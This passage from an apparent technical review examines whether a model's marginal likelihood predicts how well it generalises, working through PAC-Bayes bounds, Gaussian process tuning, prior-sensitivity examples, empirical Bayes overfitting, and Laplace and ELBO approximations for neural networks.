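The other theorem limits how badly a fitted model can do. It belongs to PAC-Bayes theory, where PAC stands for "probably approximately correct". The theory gives upper bounds on a model's expected loss on new data, and each bound holds with high probability over the random draw of the training data. Germain, Bach and colleagues (2016), in *PAC-Bayesian Theory Meets Bayesian Inference*, take the loss on an outcome $y$ with input $x$ to be $-\log p(y \mid x, \theta)$, so a model loses more when it gave the outcome a lower probability. They prove that, with probability at least $1 - \delta$,

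$$\mathbb{E}_{\theta}\,\mathbb{E}_{x,y}\big[-\log p(y \mid x, \theta)\big] \;\leq\; a + \frac{b-a}{1-e^{a-b}}\Big[1 - e^{a}\,\big(p(D)\,\delta\big)^{1/n}\Big].$$

The left side is the loss on a new observation, averaged over new observations and over parameter settings $\theta$ drawn from the posterior. On the right, $D$ is the set of $n$ training observations, drawn independently from the same source as the new ones, and $p(D)$ is their marginal likelihood. The constants $a$ and $b$ are the smallest and largest possible losses on any observation at any setting the prior allows, and the bound fails with probability at most $\delta$.

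Take $a = 0$, $b = 4$, $n = 1000$ and $\delta = 0.05$. With these limits, the model never gives an outcome a probability below $e^{-4}$, or 1.8%. Suppose the log evidence is −300. Then

$$\big(p(D)\,\delta\big)^{1/n} = \exp\left(\frac{-300 - 3.0}{1000}\right) = 0.739,$$

and the bound is $4.07 \times (1 - 0.739)$, or about 1.07. If the log evidence is −600, the bound rises to about 1.85.

The marginal likelihood appears in the bound because of a trade-off between fit and complexity. For any distribution over the parameters, the original PAC-Bayes bound depends on the sum of the total training loss, averaged over that distribution, and the distribution's Kullback–Leibler divergence from the prior, which measures how far it has moved. The posterior minimises this sum, and the minimum is $-\log p(D)$. This follows from Rougier and Priebe's split of the log evidence into fit minus flexibility,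 which holds at every $\theta$, not just at the peak of the posterior. The flexibility term averaged over the posterior is the divergence.

Germain and colleagues illustrate the trade-off with 15 noisy points from a sine curve and polynomials of degree one to seven. The divergence grows with the degree. The training loss falls sharply from degree two to degree three and only slightly after that, so the evidence is highest at degree three. The loss on 1,000 test points tends to rise above degree four.

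*Occam's Razor in Bayesian Inference* (Fortuin, 2026) relates both ideas to data compression. If a sender and a receiver agree on a model and prior in advance, the sender can encode the data in about $-\log_2 p(D)$ bits. If a model gives 1,000 yes-or-no outcomes a log evidence of −300 nats, they can be encoded in about 433 bits, less than half their original 1,000. That much compression is very unlikely unless the model captures a regularity in the data, and a regularity found in 1,000 independent cases will probably hold in the next one.

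The bound is attractive because it doesn't require any of the models to be true. Mattei concludes that the model with the highest evidence has the strongest guarantee, and considers this strong theoretical support for choosing models by evidence, especially in small samples.

That seems too generous, because the bound can be very loose. A forecaster who always gives a yes-or-no outcome a probability of 50% has a loss of 0.69. The model with a log evidence of −300 had a much lower loss on the training data, 0.3 per observation, but its bound of 1.07 doesn't even guarantee that it will beat that forecaster on new data. The model with a bound of 1.85 also won't necessarily predict worse than the one with 1.07, since each bound is only an upper limit on the loss.

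More data would not make the bound tight. If the log evidence kept falling by 0.3 per observation, the bound would settle at 1.06. Germain and colleagues derive another bound for losses without a fixed maximum, but in their simulations it also stayed above the true loss, even with a million observations. A third bound does converge to the true loss, but it gave good guarantees only from about 100,000 observations. The Bayesian posterior doesn't minimise that bound, so the bound no longer has a direct link with the evidence.

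The prior sensitivity that critics complain about also barely changes the bound. Dividing the evidence by 100 lowers its log by 4.6, which is 0.0046 per observation when there are 1,000 observations. The bound in the example rises from 1.065 to 1.079. So the theorem gives no reason to think that a hundredfold drop in the evidence from widening a prior makes the fitted model noticeably worse.

Another limitation is that the bound concerns the average loss of a single draw from the posterior. A Bayesian normally predicts with the posterior predictive distribution, which averages the probabilities from all the draws. Suppose half the draws give an outcome a probability of 0.9 and half give it 0.1. The average loss of a draw is 1.20, but the averaged probability is 0.5, which has a loss of 0.69. Averaging the probabilities first can never increase the loss, as Mattei notes, so the bound still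 holds for the posterior predictive. But the bound doesn't include how much a model gains from the averaging, and some models gain far more than others.

Finally, the analyst has to fix the prior before seeing the data. Someone who fitted the model first and then wrote down a narrow prior around the best fit would get high evidence and a low bound from the formula, but the theorem would no longer apply. The theorem does allow a choice among $L$ priors fixed in advance, provided $\delta$ is replaced with $\delta/L$. In the example, choosing the best of 1,000 priors raises the bound only from 1.07 to 1.09. This argument doesn't cover adjusting a prior with thousands of settings to the data.

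### Kernels, dimensions and symmetries

The best practical support comes from Gaussian processes, which are priors over functions. A Gaussian process's *kernel* specifies how closely the function's values at two inputs are related. Most kernels have a length-scale, roughly the distance over which the function changes appreciably. With a very short length-scale, the function can pass through every training point, so choosing the length-scale by best fit would produce a curve that wobbles between the points and predicts badly there.

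The evidence is highest at an intermediate length-scale that would typically produce data like those observed. A prior with a very short length-scale mostly generates jagged data, so it gives a low probability to data that follow a smooth curve, while a prior with a very long length-scale gives a low probability to data that bend at all.

Lotfi and colleagues, who are generally critical of using the evidence to predict generalisation, call maximising the evidence the de facto procedure for learning kernels and say that it works much better than standard cross-validation. It is also feasible in cases where cross-validation isn't. Trying every combination of ten values for each of ten kernel settings would take ten billion fits, whereas an analyst can adjust all ten settings together by following the gradient of the evidence.

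The evidence has also been successful at learning constraints. Measures of fit alone can never favour a constraint, because the constrained model is a special case of the flexible one and can't fit better. Suppose two clinics each treat ten patients, with five successes at each. One model gives both clinics the same success rate and the other gives each its own, with uniform priors on all the rates. The best fits are identical, but the evidence favours the shared rate by 2 to 1, because the other model gave more of its probability to results that differed between the clinics. With 50 successes out of 100 at each clinic the factor is 5.7, and with 500 out of 1,000 it is about 18.

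A correct constraint improves predictions because the model has less to estimate. Here the shared rate is estimated from twice as many patients as either separate rate.

Lotfi and colleagues give two examples of this from machine learning. In principal component analysis, a standard method for summarising data with many variables, the analyst may assume that the data lie close to a subspace of much lower dimension, and must then choose that dimension. Maximum likelihood always selects the largest dimension available, and Lotfi and colleagues describe cross-validation as cumbersome and inaccurate for this purpose. The evidence works well in practice, and it converges to the true dimension as the data grow. It can also detect symmetries, for example by testing whether rotating an image leaves its label unchanged.

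In all these cases the prior describes something that could plausibly have produced the data. A length-scale or a rotational symmetry is a property of the function being learned, so a prior that gets it wrong makes bad forecasts early on and usually for a long time afterwards. This is the condition that the cross-validation identity left open. Individual weights in a large neural network have no such meaning, so experiments on those networks are a harder test.

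### What happens as the data grow

For a well-behaved model with $k$ parameters and a large sample, the log evidence is roughly

$$\log p(y_{1:n} \mid M) \approx \log p(y_{1:n} \mid \hat{\theta}, M) - \frac{k}{2} \log n,$$

where $\hat{\theta}$ is the best-fitting setting. A model that can't match the true process loses a fixed amount per observation on average, so its deficit grows in proportion to $n$. The penalty for extra parameters grows much more slowly. MacKay saw this difference when he plotted the evidence for polynomials of increasing degree. The curve climbed steeply while the polynomials were too simple and then sloped gently downwards once they were too complex.

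If one of the candidate models is true, then under fairly general conditions it eventually has the highest evidence, a property statisticians call model selection consistency. Models that can't match the truth fall behind quickly. Models that contain the truth along with unnecessary parameters also fall behind, with log evidence lower by about $\frac{1}{2}\log n$ for each extra parameter, where $n$ is the number of observations. Consistency requires, among other things, that the prior gives some probability to the neighbourhood of the true parameter values.

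MacKay also argued that the evidence can't *systematically* reject the truth, and a version of this holds at any sample size. If the true parameters are drawn from the true model's prior, the expected log Bayes factor for that model over any rival is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between their prior predictive distributions, which is never negative. The evidence can still favour the wrong model on an individual data set, or when the prior poorly describes where the parameters came from.

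Fong and Holmes give an example of the second problem. They simulated 100 observations from a straight line and compared the line with a constant. The evidence favoured the line by 13 to 1 when the prior standard deviation on the slope was 1, but favoured the constant by 7 to 1 when it was 100. Because the evidence is consistent, more data would eventually correct this kind of mistake. By a rough calculation, another 100 observations with the same pattern would put the line ahead by about 13 to 1, even with the wide prior.

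Leave-one-out cross-validation isn't consistent in this sense. Fong and Holmes cite a result that, in linear models, cross-validation finds the true model reliably only if the held-out share of the data approaches 100% as the sample grows. When the true mean is zero, for instance, leave-one-out chooses a model with a free mean over one that fixes the mean at zero about 16% of the time, however large the sample. This matters much less for prediction than for deciding whether the mean is zero, because estimating an unnecessary mean from 100 observations raises the log loss by only about 0.005 nats per new observation.

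Usually none of the models is true. Mattei notes that statisticians then tend to look for the model closest to the truth in Kullback–Leibler divergence, which here is the average log probability lost per observation by using the model instead of the truth. With enough data, the closest model normally has the highest evidence. Its best parameter setting also gives new data the highest average log probability, so in the long run choosing by evidence and choosing by generalisation lead to the same model, provided that one model is strictly closer than the rest.

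They disagree on how much the choice matters. Mattei warns that a model can have a posterior probability near one without being much better than the others. If two false models differ by 0.01 nats per observation, their predictive probabilities differ by about 1% on average, which few users would notice. But after 1,000 observations, the expected log Bayes factor between them is 10, which corresponds to odds of about 22,000 to 1.

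## The case that a prior can score badly and still generalise best

Choosing a model by its marginal likelihood usually gives the same result as choosing by generalisation when there is enough data, but this can require far more data than anyone has. Lotfi and colleagues argue that the two criteria can rank models in opposite orders at ordinary sample sizes. Their paper won an Outstanding Paper award at the International Conference on Machine Learning in 2022, and its argument has become the main case against using the marginal likelihood to choose a model for prediction.

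### Judging a prior and judging a posterior

The argument is that the marginal likelihood scores the prior's predictions, while a fitted model predicts new data from the posterior. A prior with a low score can therefore still lead to a good posterior.

Suppose a prior spreads its probability over a huge number of possibilities that can easily be told apart with a few observations. It gives the observed data a low probability because it also allows for many other datasets. But after those few observations, the posterior may be very close to the truth. A second prior might put most of its probability on settings that fit moderately well and almost none on the best ones. It can have the higher marginal likelihood and still predict worse. Lotfi and colleagues add that someone might reasonably design a prior of the first kind to get a model that learns quickly.

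As with the Mercury comparison, they don't regard any of this as a defect in the evidence, which they say "*should* be sensitive to the prior". They object to people using the evidence, which tests priors, to choose between trained models.

A LessWrong post, *cross validation vs bayesian model comparison*, makes the same distinction with a simulated 100-sided die. One model assumes the die is fair, and the other learns the frequency of each face, starting from a uniform prior over the frequencies. When the die is fair, the evidence increasingly favours the fair model as the rolls accumulate, while the difference in cross-validation scores stays roughly flat. By a rough calculation, after 10,000 rolls the evidence favours the fair model by about 187 nats, but that model's advantage in predicting the next roll is only about 0.005 nats. The evidence gap is so much larger because it includes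 the thousands of poor forecasts the learning model made before it was nearly right.

The post also gives a reason to care about those 187 nats. Two models can make the same predictions about future rolls but have different implications for the die itself. A fair die should be physically symmetrical, which someone could check with calipers, whereas the learning model implies nothing about the die's shape.

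### Ten observations

The evidence favours the better predictor in the die example, but it can also favour the worse one. Suppose ten observations with known variance 1 have an average of 0, which is also the true mean. Prior A on the mean is $N(0, 100^2)$, which is very wide but centred on the true mean. Prior B is $N(1, 0.25^2)$, which is narrow and centred four of its standard deviations away from the true mean.

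The formulas for the normal mean give exact results:

| | Prior A | Prior B |
|---|---|---|
| Density given to the average of 0 | 0.0040 | 0.0456 |
| Posterior mean | 0 | 0.615 |
| Forecast for the next observation | $N(0,\ 1.10)$ | $N(0.615,\ 1.04)$ |
| Expected log probability of the next observation | −1.42 | −1.60 |

The marginal likelihood favours B by about 11 to 1. But A predicts a new observation better by 0.18 nats, so it typically assigns about 20% more probability to the actual outcome. B's prior counts for as much as 16 observations and still pulls its posterior towards 1, while A's prior has almost no influence left.

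B gets its lead in the running total of forecast scores from the first observation. Averaged over the data sets that the true distribution could produce, B beats A by 3.6 nats on that observation and loses to it on every later one. The next nine losses total less than 3.6 nats, so B is still ahead after ten observations. If the average stays at 0 as more data arrive, the evidence favours A only from the 44th observation. By then A's advantage on the next observation has shrunk to about 0.035 nats, so the choice between them hardly matters.

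In a similar comparison by Lotfi and colleagues, a prior with mean 2 and variance 0.07 fit the data poorly but still got higher evidence than a vague prior. They used this result to refute a claim by Lyle and others that models which learn from fewer observations always get higher evidence. The claim would be true if all models started with equally good forecasts, but a vague prior's first forecast is much worse than the others.

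A defender of the evidence can fairly say that both priors are bad. A standard normal prior, $N(0, 1)$, would have 8 times the evidence of B and 95 times that of A, and it predicts new data practically as well as A does. Had it been among the candidates, choosing by the evidence would have led to a good prior. The reversal occurs only when all the candidate priors that would predict well are much too wide. Vague priors are common enough that this possibility can't be dismissed.

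### Waves, and a better prior for them

In the Fourier experiment, Lotfi and colleagues compare two models that differ in how many parameters they have. Each describes a curve as a sum of sine and cosine waves:

$$f(x) = \sum_{d=1}^{D} \big[a_d \sin(dx) + b_d \cos(dx)\big].$$

They generated data with $D = 9$, drawing the coefficients at each frequency $d$ from a normal distribution with standard deviation $1/d^2$, so the higher frequencies contributed very little. They took 100 points between 0 and 1 and added noise with a standard deviation of 0.1. They fitted an order-9 model, which contains the true function, and an order-3 model, which doesn't. Every coefficient in both models had a standard normal prior.

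The order-9 model fits the true curve much better, and the order-3 model gives an overly simple one. Yet the log evidence is 53.8 for order 3 and 28.9 for order 9, which is about 65 billion to 1 in favour of the worse model. (The paper prints 28.9 again as the order-9 model's score on the last part of the data, so one of the two figures may be a misprint.)

The learning curves, averaged over 200 orderings of the data, show the same preference. The order-9 model predicts better after about 50 observations, but the marginal likelihood is higher for order 3 until there are 297, so selecting by marginal likelihood gives the worse predictor for nearly 250 sample sizes.

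A poster by Kirsch (2023), *Bayesian Model Selection*, distinguishes two reasons a model can do badly in small samples, which are misspecification and conflict between its prior and the data. The model with less of one problem may have more of the other. Here order 3 is misspecified, and order 9 has the worse prior. Order 9 eventually wins because prior-data conflict fades as the data grow and misspecification does not. Kirsch warns that a "low" amount of data in this sense can still be a lot.

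Lotfi and colleagues then changed only the prior of the order-9 model, giving the coefficients at frequency $d$ a standard deviation of $1/d^2$. The original standard normal prior gave the ninth-frequency coefficients the same scale as the first, although they were typically 81 times smaller. The corrected model forecasts about as well as order 3 in small samples and about as well as the original order 9 in large ones. At 100 observations it also has the highest evidence of the three.

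This result seems to support the evidence's defenders. The original order-9 model's low score indicated a problem with its prior, and fixing the prior produced a model that does well at every sample size. MacKay advised responding this way when the evidence and test error disagree. The experiment also counts against the common advice to use small models for small data sets, since a large model with a sensible prior did just as well.

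But the corrected prior is the distribution that generated the coefficients, which an analyst with real data would not have. Lotfi and colleagues say that people compare models because they are unsure which prior is reasonable. The differences in evidence also do not match the differences in predictions. At 100 observations, the corrected model and the original order-9 model make almost identical predictions, yet their evidence differs by about 25 nats. The corrected model and the order-3 model make clearly different predictions, but their evidence is about the same. The experiment therefore supports using the evidence to find a better prior, but not treating a difference in evidence as a difference in future performance.

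### The same thing in a novel

The pattern also appears outside simulations. Van Erven, Grünwald and de Rooij (2008), in *Catching Up Faster by Switching Sooner*, found it when they used two simple models to predict the text of *The Picture of Dorian Gray* one character at a time. The first-order model predicted each character from the previous one, and the second-order model from the previous two. Both started with uniform priors on their probabilities.

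The first-order model predicted better for about the first 100,000 characters and built up a lead of 40,000 bits. The second-order model predicted better after that but didn't catch up until about character 310,000. Over the 210,000 characters in between, the second-order model's predictions were better by about 0.19 bits per character on average, but the first-order model still had the higher marginal likelihood.

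Some subjective Bayesians told van Erven and colleagues that this was a case of "garbage in, garbage out". They argued, with good reason, that anyone who sincerely believed these models and priors would give such a large late reversal a probability of at most $2^{-40{,}000}$. Either the models or the priors must therefore be wrong and should be replaced with better ones. Van Erven and colleagues agree that better models are worth having, but reply that correct priors may be impossible to obtain, that people have to work with wrong models all the time, and that a hurried practitioner wants the best predictions from the models at hand.

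Their solution puts a prior on *sequences* of models, so that the analyst can use one model for small samples and another for large ones. This "switch distribution" starts to follow the second-order model almost as soon as that model forecasts better. It is still a Bayesian mixture, and its evidence is about 40,000 bits higher than that of the usual mixture. As with the waves, the evidence identified the better prior once somebody had thought of it, but was a poor guide when the comparison included only the original two models.

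### Priors fitted to the data

The opposite failure is a prior that scores well and generalises badly. The easiest way to produce one is to choose the prior after seeing the data. Suppose we measure 100 different quantities once each, with noise of variance 1, and all the true values are zero. One analyst's prior fixes every value at zero. Another analyst waits for the results and fixes each value at its measurement. The second prior scores about 50 nats higher on these data. When we measure everything again, it scores about 0.5 nats lower per measurement, because it was fitted to the noise in the first set.

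The defenders of prior-sensitive tests exclude a prior like this because it predicted nothing. But empirical Bayes, which chooses the prior's settings by maximising the evidence, can come close to it, and the more freedom the settings have, the closer it can come. If the second analyst had used a single prior $N(0, s^2)$ for all 100 quantities and tuned only $s$, the result would have been fine, because the evidence is highest at the correct value, $s = 0$, when the squared measurements average 1.

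If an analyst can choose any prior, maximising the evidence doesn't protect against overfitting at all. *Deep Ensembles Secretly Perform Empirical Bayes* (Loaiza-Ganem, Villecroze and Wang, 2025) considers this case. The evidence is the average of the likelihood over the prior, so it can't exceed the highest likelihood of any single parameter setting. It reaches that maximum exactly when the prior puts all its probability on the best-fitting settings, so maximising the evidence becomes ordinary maximum likelihood.

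To show the problem, Lotfi and colleagues generated 100 evenly spaced points from a smooth Gaussian process and trained two Gaussian process models on the first 50. The first model had a constant mean. The second used a neural network with two hidden layers of 50 units as its mean, and they chose the network's weights by maximising the marginal likelihood. The second model matched the training points but made confident, wrong predictions for the other 50. The first model's predictions for those points weren't especially accurate either, but its uncertainty was reasonable.

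The formula for the log evidence shows why nothing restrained the network:

$$\log p(y) = -\tfrac{1}{2}(y - m)^{\top} K^{-1} (y - m) - \tfrac{1}{2}\log |K| - \tfrac{n}{2}\log 2\pi.$$

Here $m$ contains the prior mean at each training point and $K$ the covariances, including noise. The second term penalises a prior that allows too many different functions, but it doesn't involve $m$, so a network with about 2,700 weights could move $m$ towards the 50 data points without increasing the penalty. The quantity being maximised was a marginal likelihood for the function but an ordinary likelihood for the weights. If the analyst had put a prior on the weights and averaged over them too, the result would have penalised the network's flexibility.

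This is easy to miss because people often describe the evidence as a built-in Occam's razor. Lotfi and colleagues point to a 2017 proposal by Iwata and Ghahramani for a very similar model, on the grounds that Bayesian inference "can help alleviate overfitting". In 2025, *Learning Hyperparameters via a Data-Emphasized Variational Objective* still described maximising the evidence as a way to train on all the data without overfitting. That is a reasonable hope for a handful of settings, but not for thousands. (The PAC-Bayes guarantee doesn't help, because it requires a prior fixed in advance.)

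### Tuning that makes a model too simple

Empirical Bayes can also underfit. To include a good setting far from the centre of the prior, the analyst may have to widen the prior over many bad settings in between, and the evidence penalises this.

Suppose parameter values between −1 and 1 fit the data moderately well, values between 9.5 and 10.5 fit ten times better, and all others fit hopelessly. The truth is near 10. The analyst can choose a uniform prior from −1 to 1 or one from −10.5 to 10.5. Setting the moderate likelihood at 1, the evidence is 1 for the narrow prior. For the wide prior it is

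$$\frac{2 \times 1 + 1 \times 10}{21} = 0.57.$$

An analyst who picks the prior with the higher evidence therefore rules out the truth. With the wide prior, the posterior would have put 83% of its probability near 10. More data can correct the choice. If doubling the data raises the likelihood ratio from 10 to 100, the evidence favours the wide prior by 4.9 to 1.

Picking one prior when the odds were only 1.75 to 1 is part of the trouble. An analyst who started with even odds between the two priors and averaged over them would have given the region near 10 a 30% probability at the smaller sample size.

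Lotfi and colleagues found a bias towards simple functions when they tuned the length-scale of a Gaussian process by maximising the evidence. In 100 data sets simulated with a length-scale of 4, the value with the highest evidence was on average too long, particularly with fewer than 20 points, so the fitted curves were too smooth. The bias disappears with more data. It is a form of overfitting. If the analyst could choose the covariances freely, the evidence would be highest when all the points were perfectly correlated in the pattern the data showed, and a long length-scale comes closer to this than a short one.

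A second experiment used a different kernel and 50 points. When the noise was set to its true level, the evidence was an adequate guide to the kernel's shape. When it was set to twice that level, the evidence was highest for a shape that gave almost the lowest log probability of test data. So a mistake in one part of a model can make the evidence a poor guide to another part.

In *Probabilistic Zeeman-Doppler imaging of stellar magnetic fields* (2025), astronomers mapped the magnetic field of the star tau Scorpii. When they tuned a single setting of their prior by maximising the evidence, they got a field inconsistent with their physical assumptions. They also found that the evidence was sensitive to small changes in the setting, and concluded that the evidence wasn't useful for this problem. The case shows that maximising the evidence can give an implausible result even when there are few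 settings to tune. It doesn't directly show bad predictions, because their standard was physical plausibility.

### Does the evidence miss the benefit of averaging?

Lotfi and colleagues also argue that the evidence, like the PAC-Bayes bound, is more closely related to the performance of individual posterior draws than to the performance of their averaged predictions, so it can't measure how much a model gains from averaging. This objection would apply even to a well-chosen prior.

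The argument rests on an identity. Rougier and Priebe's split of the log evidence into fit minus flexibility gives the same total at every setting $\theta$, so averaging it over the posterior leaves the log evidence unchanged:

$$\log p(y) = \mathbb{E}_{\theta \sim p(\theta \mid y)}\big[\log p(y \mid \theta)\big] - \mathrm{KL}\big(p(\theta \mid y)\,\|\,p(\theta)\big).$$

The first term is the average fit of a single posterior draw, and the second is the posterior's divergence from the prior. For the ten observations, measuring fit relative to a mean of exactly 0, the two terms are:

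| | Prior A | Prior B |
|---|---|---|
| Average fit of a posterior draw | −0.50 | −2.09 |
| Divergence from the prior | 5.26 | 1.23 |
| Log evidence (fit minus divergence) | −5.76 | −3.32 |

A's posterior fits the data better and loses only because it moved so far from its prior.

Suppose several different sets of a neural network's weights fit the training data equally well, and one prior covers all of them while another covers only one. A posterior draw fits equally well under either prior. The posterior's divergence from the prior can also be the same, because the wider prior gives a proportionally wider posterior. The two priors then have the same marginal likelihood. But Wilson and Izmailov argue in *Bayesian Deep Learning and a Probabilistic Perspective of Generalization* that neural networks gain a lot from averaging over such different solutions, which would be possible only with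 the first prior.

At first sight the chain rule contradicts this, because each forecast in the running total that makes up the log evidence is already an average over the posterior at that point. The evidence does include some of the benefit of averaging. With prior A, for instance, it includes a gain of about 0.65 nats, on average, from forecasting the second observation by averaging instead of using a single posterior draw.

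Both identities are exact, so they must be compatible, and a small example shows how. Suppose solution P gives the actual outcome a probability of 0.2 in one training case and 0.8 in another, and solution Q does the reverse. Compare priors that contain only P, only Q, or half of each:

| Prior | Probability of first outcome | Probability of second outcome | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| P only | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.16 |
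| Q only | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.16 |
| Half P, half Q | 0.5 | 0.32 | 0.16 |

Either solution alone has a geometric mean of 0.4 per case. The mixture does better on the first case, at 0.5, but loses that gain on the second. Q did well on the first case, so it gets 80% of the weight for the second, where it does badly.

After both cases, the weights on P and Q are equal again. If new cases resemble the old ones and the analyst doesn't keep updating, the mixture gives each outcome a probability of 0.5, compared with a geometric mean of 0.4 for P or Q alone. This improvement of 0.22 nats per case is not reflected in the evidence.

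The difference comes from the updating, which shifts weight towards one solution on the assumption that a single solution is right throughout. Van Erven and colleagues note that a Bayesian mixture can never score higher over a whole sequence than its best component. A fixed mixture scored on separate new cases can beat every component, though on average only if none of them is the true distribution.

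So the objection still holds, but in a narrower form. The evidence includes the effect of averaging in every forecast it adds up, but it can leave out the benefit of combining solutions that remain tied after all the training data and make different mistakes.

Lotfi and colleagues give a weaker illustration. They take observations from a normal distribution with mean $\sin(w)$ and put a uniform prior on $w$ from $-\alpha$ to $\alpha$. Widening the prior takes in more values of $w$ that are equally good, and the evidence stays roughly constant. But because the sine function repeats, those values all make the same predictions and averaging them gains nothing, so the evidence should barely change.

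Loaiza-Ganem and colleagues' result about unlimited priors illustrates this better. A deep ensemble trains several networks from different random starting points and averages their predictions. If all the networks reach the highest possible likelihood, a prior concentrated on one of them has the same evidence as a prior spread over all of them. Yet ensembles usually predict better than a single network, and Loaiza-Ganem and colleagues note that ensembles also typically outperform Bayesian neural networks with priors fixed in advance. They see ensembles as a form of empirical Bayes and take their result to justify using them. The result also shows that a prior built entirely from the data doesn't always generalise badly, and may do well if it includes enough different solutions.

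### When the evidence is itself an approximation

For large models nobody can compute the exact evidence, and some failures come from the substitute. One common substitute is the *evidence lower bound*. It replaces the posterior in the identity above with a simpler distribution $q$:

$$\log p(y) \geq \mathbb{E}_{\theta \sim q}\big[\log p(y \mid \theta)\big] - \mathrm{KL}\big(q(\theta)\,\|\,p(\theta)\big).$$

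The two sides are equal when $q$ is the true posterior. Otherwise the bound is too low by an amount that depends on the model's settings, so maximising it can lead to different settings from maximising the evidence.

Harvey, Pleiss and Hughes (2026), in *Occam's Razor is Only as Sharp as Your ELBO*, work out the direction of the error in linear regression, where the bound can be compared with the exact evidence. They tune the strength of the signal and the variance of the noise. They prove that letting $q$ ignore all correlations between the weights, a popular simplification, overstates the uncertainty of the model's predictions at the training points. Tuning with the bound then attributes too much of the data to noise and too little to signal, so the model underfits. A more flexible $q$, which allows some correlations but keeps a separate variance for the remaining weights, gives an error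 in the same direction.

A third form of $q$ allows uncertainty in only a few directions and fixes it at nearly zero in the rest. This overstates the signal, and the model overfits. Harvey and colleagues know of nobody who has used this form in practice, so underfitting is the more realistic danger.

The Laplace approximation, which MacKay used for neural networks, treats the posterior as a single normal peak. In the sine example, it misses all the peaks but one, so its estimate of the evidence keeps falling as the prior widens even though the true value hardly changes. An analyst relying on it would wrongly conclude that the evidence penalises wide priors in this example. Lotfi and colleagues compute the evidence exactly in their Fourier and Gaussian-process experiments, so approximation error can't explain those results. It could affect experiments on large neural networks, where the evidence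 has to be approximated.

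## What experiments on neural networks show

Nobody has computed the exact marginal likelihood of a modern neural network. It averages the likelihood over every setting of what may be millions of weights, and almost all the settings that a typical prior allows fit the data terribly. A random sample of settings from the prior would almost never include the ones that contribute most of the total. Experiments therefore rely on other estimates. When an estimate fails to predict test performance, the cause may be the marginal likelihood itself or an error in the estimate.

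### The Laplace approximation

The most common estimate is the Laplace approximation, which MacKay used in the 1990s. Training first finds the weights $w^*$ that maximise the prior times the likelihood. As *Invariance Learning in Deep Neural Networks with Differentiable Laplace Approximations* (2022) explains, the method then replaces the log of that product with its second-order Taylor expansion around $w^*$. The result is a bell curve with the same height and curvature at the peak, and the area under it is the estimate:

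$$\log p(D) \approx \log p(D \mid w^*) + \log p(w^*) + \frac{k}{2}\log 2\pi - \frac{1}{2}\log |H|.$$

Here $k$ is the number of weights and $H$ is the Hessian, a matrix of the curvatures at the peak. A sharper peak covers less area, so its estimate is lower.

This goes wrong if there are other peaks, as in the sine example from Lotfi and colleagues, where the data have mean $\sin(w)$ and the prior on $w$ is uniform from $-\alpha$ to $\alpha$. Suppose 100 observations with variance 1 average 0.5. The best fits are then $w = \pi/6$ and $w = 5\pi/6$, and both repeat every $2\pi$. The curvature at each peak is $100\cos^2(\pi/6) = 75$, so the area under one peak, relative to its height, is about $\sqrt{2\pi/75} = 0.289$. Multiplying by the prior's height gives a Laplace estimate of $0.289/(2\alpha)$. The exact evidence adds up all the peaks within the prior's range:

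| $\alpha$ | Peaks in range | Exact evidence, relative to the best fit | Laplace estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.147 | 0.145 |
| $\pi$ | 2 | 0.093 | 0.046 |
| $10\pi$ | 20 | 0.093 | 0.0046 |
| $100\pi$ | 200 | 0.093 | 0.00046 |

With one peak in range, the Laplace estimate nearly agrees with the exact evidence. As the range widens further, the exact evidence levels off, because a range ten times wider contains ten times as many peaks, each with a tenth of the prior density. The Laplace estimate keeps falling in proportion to $1/\alpha$, and in the last row it is 200 times too low.

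Large networks need further shortcuts. ResNet-18, a standard image classifier, has about 11 million weights, so its Hessian has about 125 trillion entries, and practical versions keep only the diagonal or a few blocks. The estimate, unlike the exact evidence, can also change when an analyst describes the same model with different parameters.

### Choosing architectures by estimated evidence

Immer, Bauer and colleagues (2021) applied MacKay's method to larger networks in *Scalable Marginal Likelihood Estimation for Model Selection in Deep Learning*. They gave each layer's weights a normal prior with its own width. Every few passes through the training data, they computed the Laplace estimate of the marginal likelihood and adjusted the widths to raise it. This took about twice as long as ordinary training and needed no validation data.

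The method worked well on the whole. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, a convolutional network reached 80.5% test accuracy with it, compared with 77.4% when cross-validation set the prior's width. On eight small regression problems, the method matched or beat cross-validation on six. It failed badly on one of the other two, a problem about yachts, where the most complete version of the approximation had a test loss of 5.89 nats per observation, compared with 1.01 for the best cross-validated method.

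Immer and colleagues then ranked architectures by their estimated marginal likelihood. They trained about 40 networks for each data set. Those for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 (which has 100 classes) ranged in width from 2 to 64 and in depth from 1 to 110. The rank correlation between the estimate and test accuracy was 0.97 on both of these sets, where 1 would mean identical rankings. It was 0.69 on FashionMNIST, a set of small pictures of clothing. They think the correlation was lower on FashionMNIST because the estimate was often higher for a much smaller network than for a slightly more accurate one.

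A correlation of 0.97 is high, but the pool includes networks of width 2, so it probably contains some very weak networks. Telling weak networks from strong ones is easier than choosing among good ones.

The estimates can also rank networks correctly while being far from the exact values. Two versions of the approximation gave the CIFAR-10 convolutional network log evidence of −0.967 and −1.359 per training image, a difference of 19,600 nats over 50,000 images, although the networks trained with them had almost the same test accuracy. A residual network (one with connections that skip layers) had higher log evidence than the convolutional network under both versions, by 12,500 nats under the first and about 24,000 under the second.

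### The dispute over training speed

Another way to estimate the log evidence uses the fact that it is the sum of the log probabilities the model assigns to each observation given the earlier ones. If the loss on each new observation is its negative log probability, the area under the curve of loss against the number of observations already seen is minus the log evidence. Lyle, Schut and colleagues (2020), in *A Bayesian Perspective on Training Speed and Model Selection*, proposed estimating this area by drawing parameters from the posterior after each observation and scoring their prediction of the next.

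With one draw per observation, the estimate is on average too low. Lyle and colleagues show that the shortfall is the sum of the divergences between each posterior and the next, which can be very large for a vague prior. For the normal mean with prior standard deviation 100 and a first observation of 0.3, the log predictive density is −5.5, but the average log density from a single draw is about −5,001, because most draws are far from 0.3. With a prior standard deviation of 1, they are −1.29 and −1.46. The single-draw estimate penalises vague priors far more than the evidence does. Averaging the probabilities from several draws before taking the log reduces the problem.

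For linear models, these draws take little computation beyond ordinary training. If gradient descent starts from a random draw from the prior and runs to convergence on the data so far, it ends at an exact draw from the posterior, under certain assumptions about the noise. The same is true of some infinitely wide networks. For these models, Lyle and colleagues proved that a sum of training losses gives a lower bound on the log evidence.

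Ordinary training of a finite network doesn't produce posterior draws, so the link is a conjecture for these networks. The paper tests it on several small convolutional networks trained on FashionMNIST, averaging over ten runs. Lower total training loss correlated strongly with lower test loss across the networks. The paper describes this evidence as preliminary.

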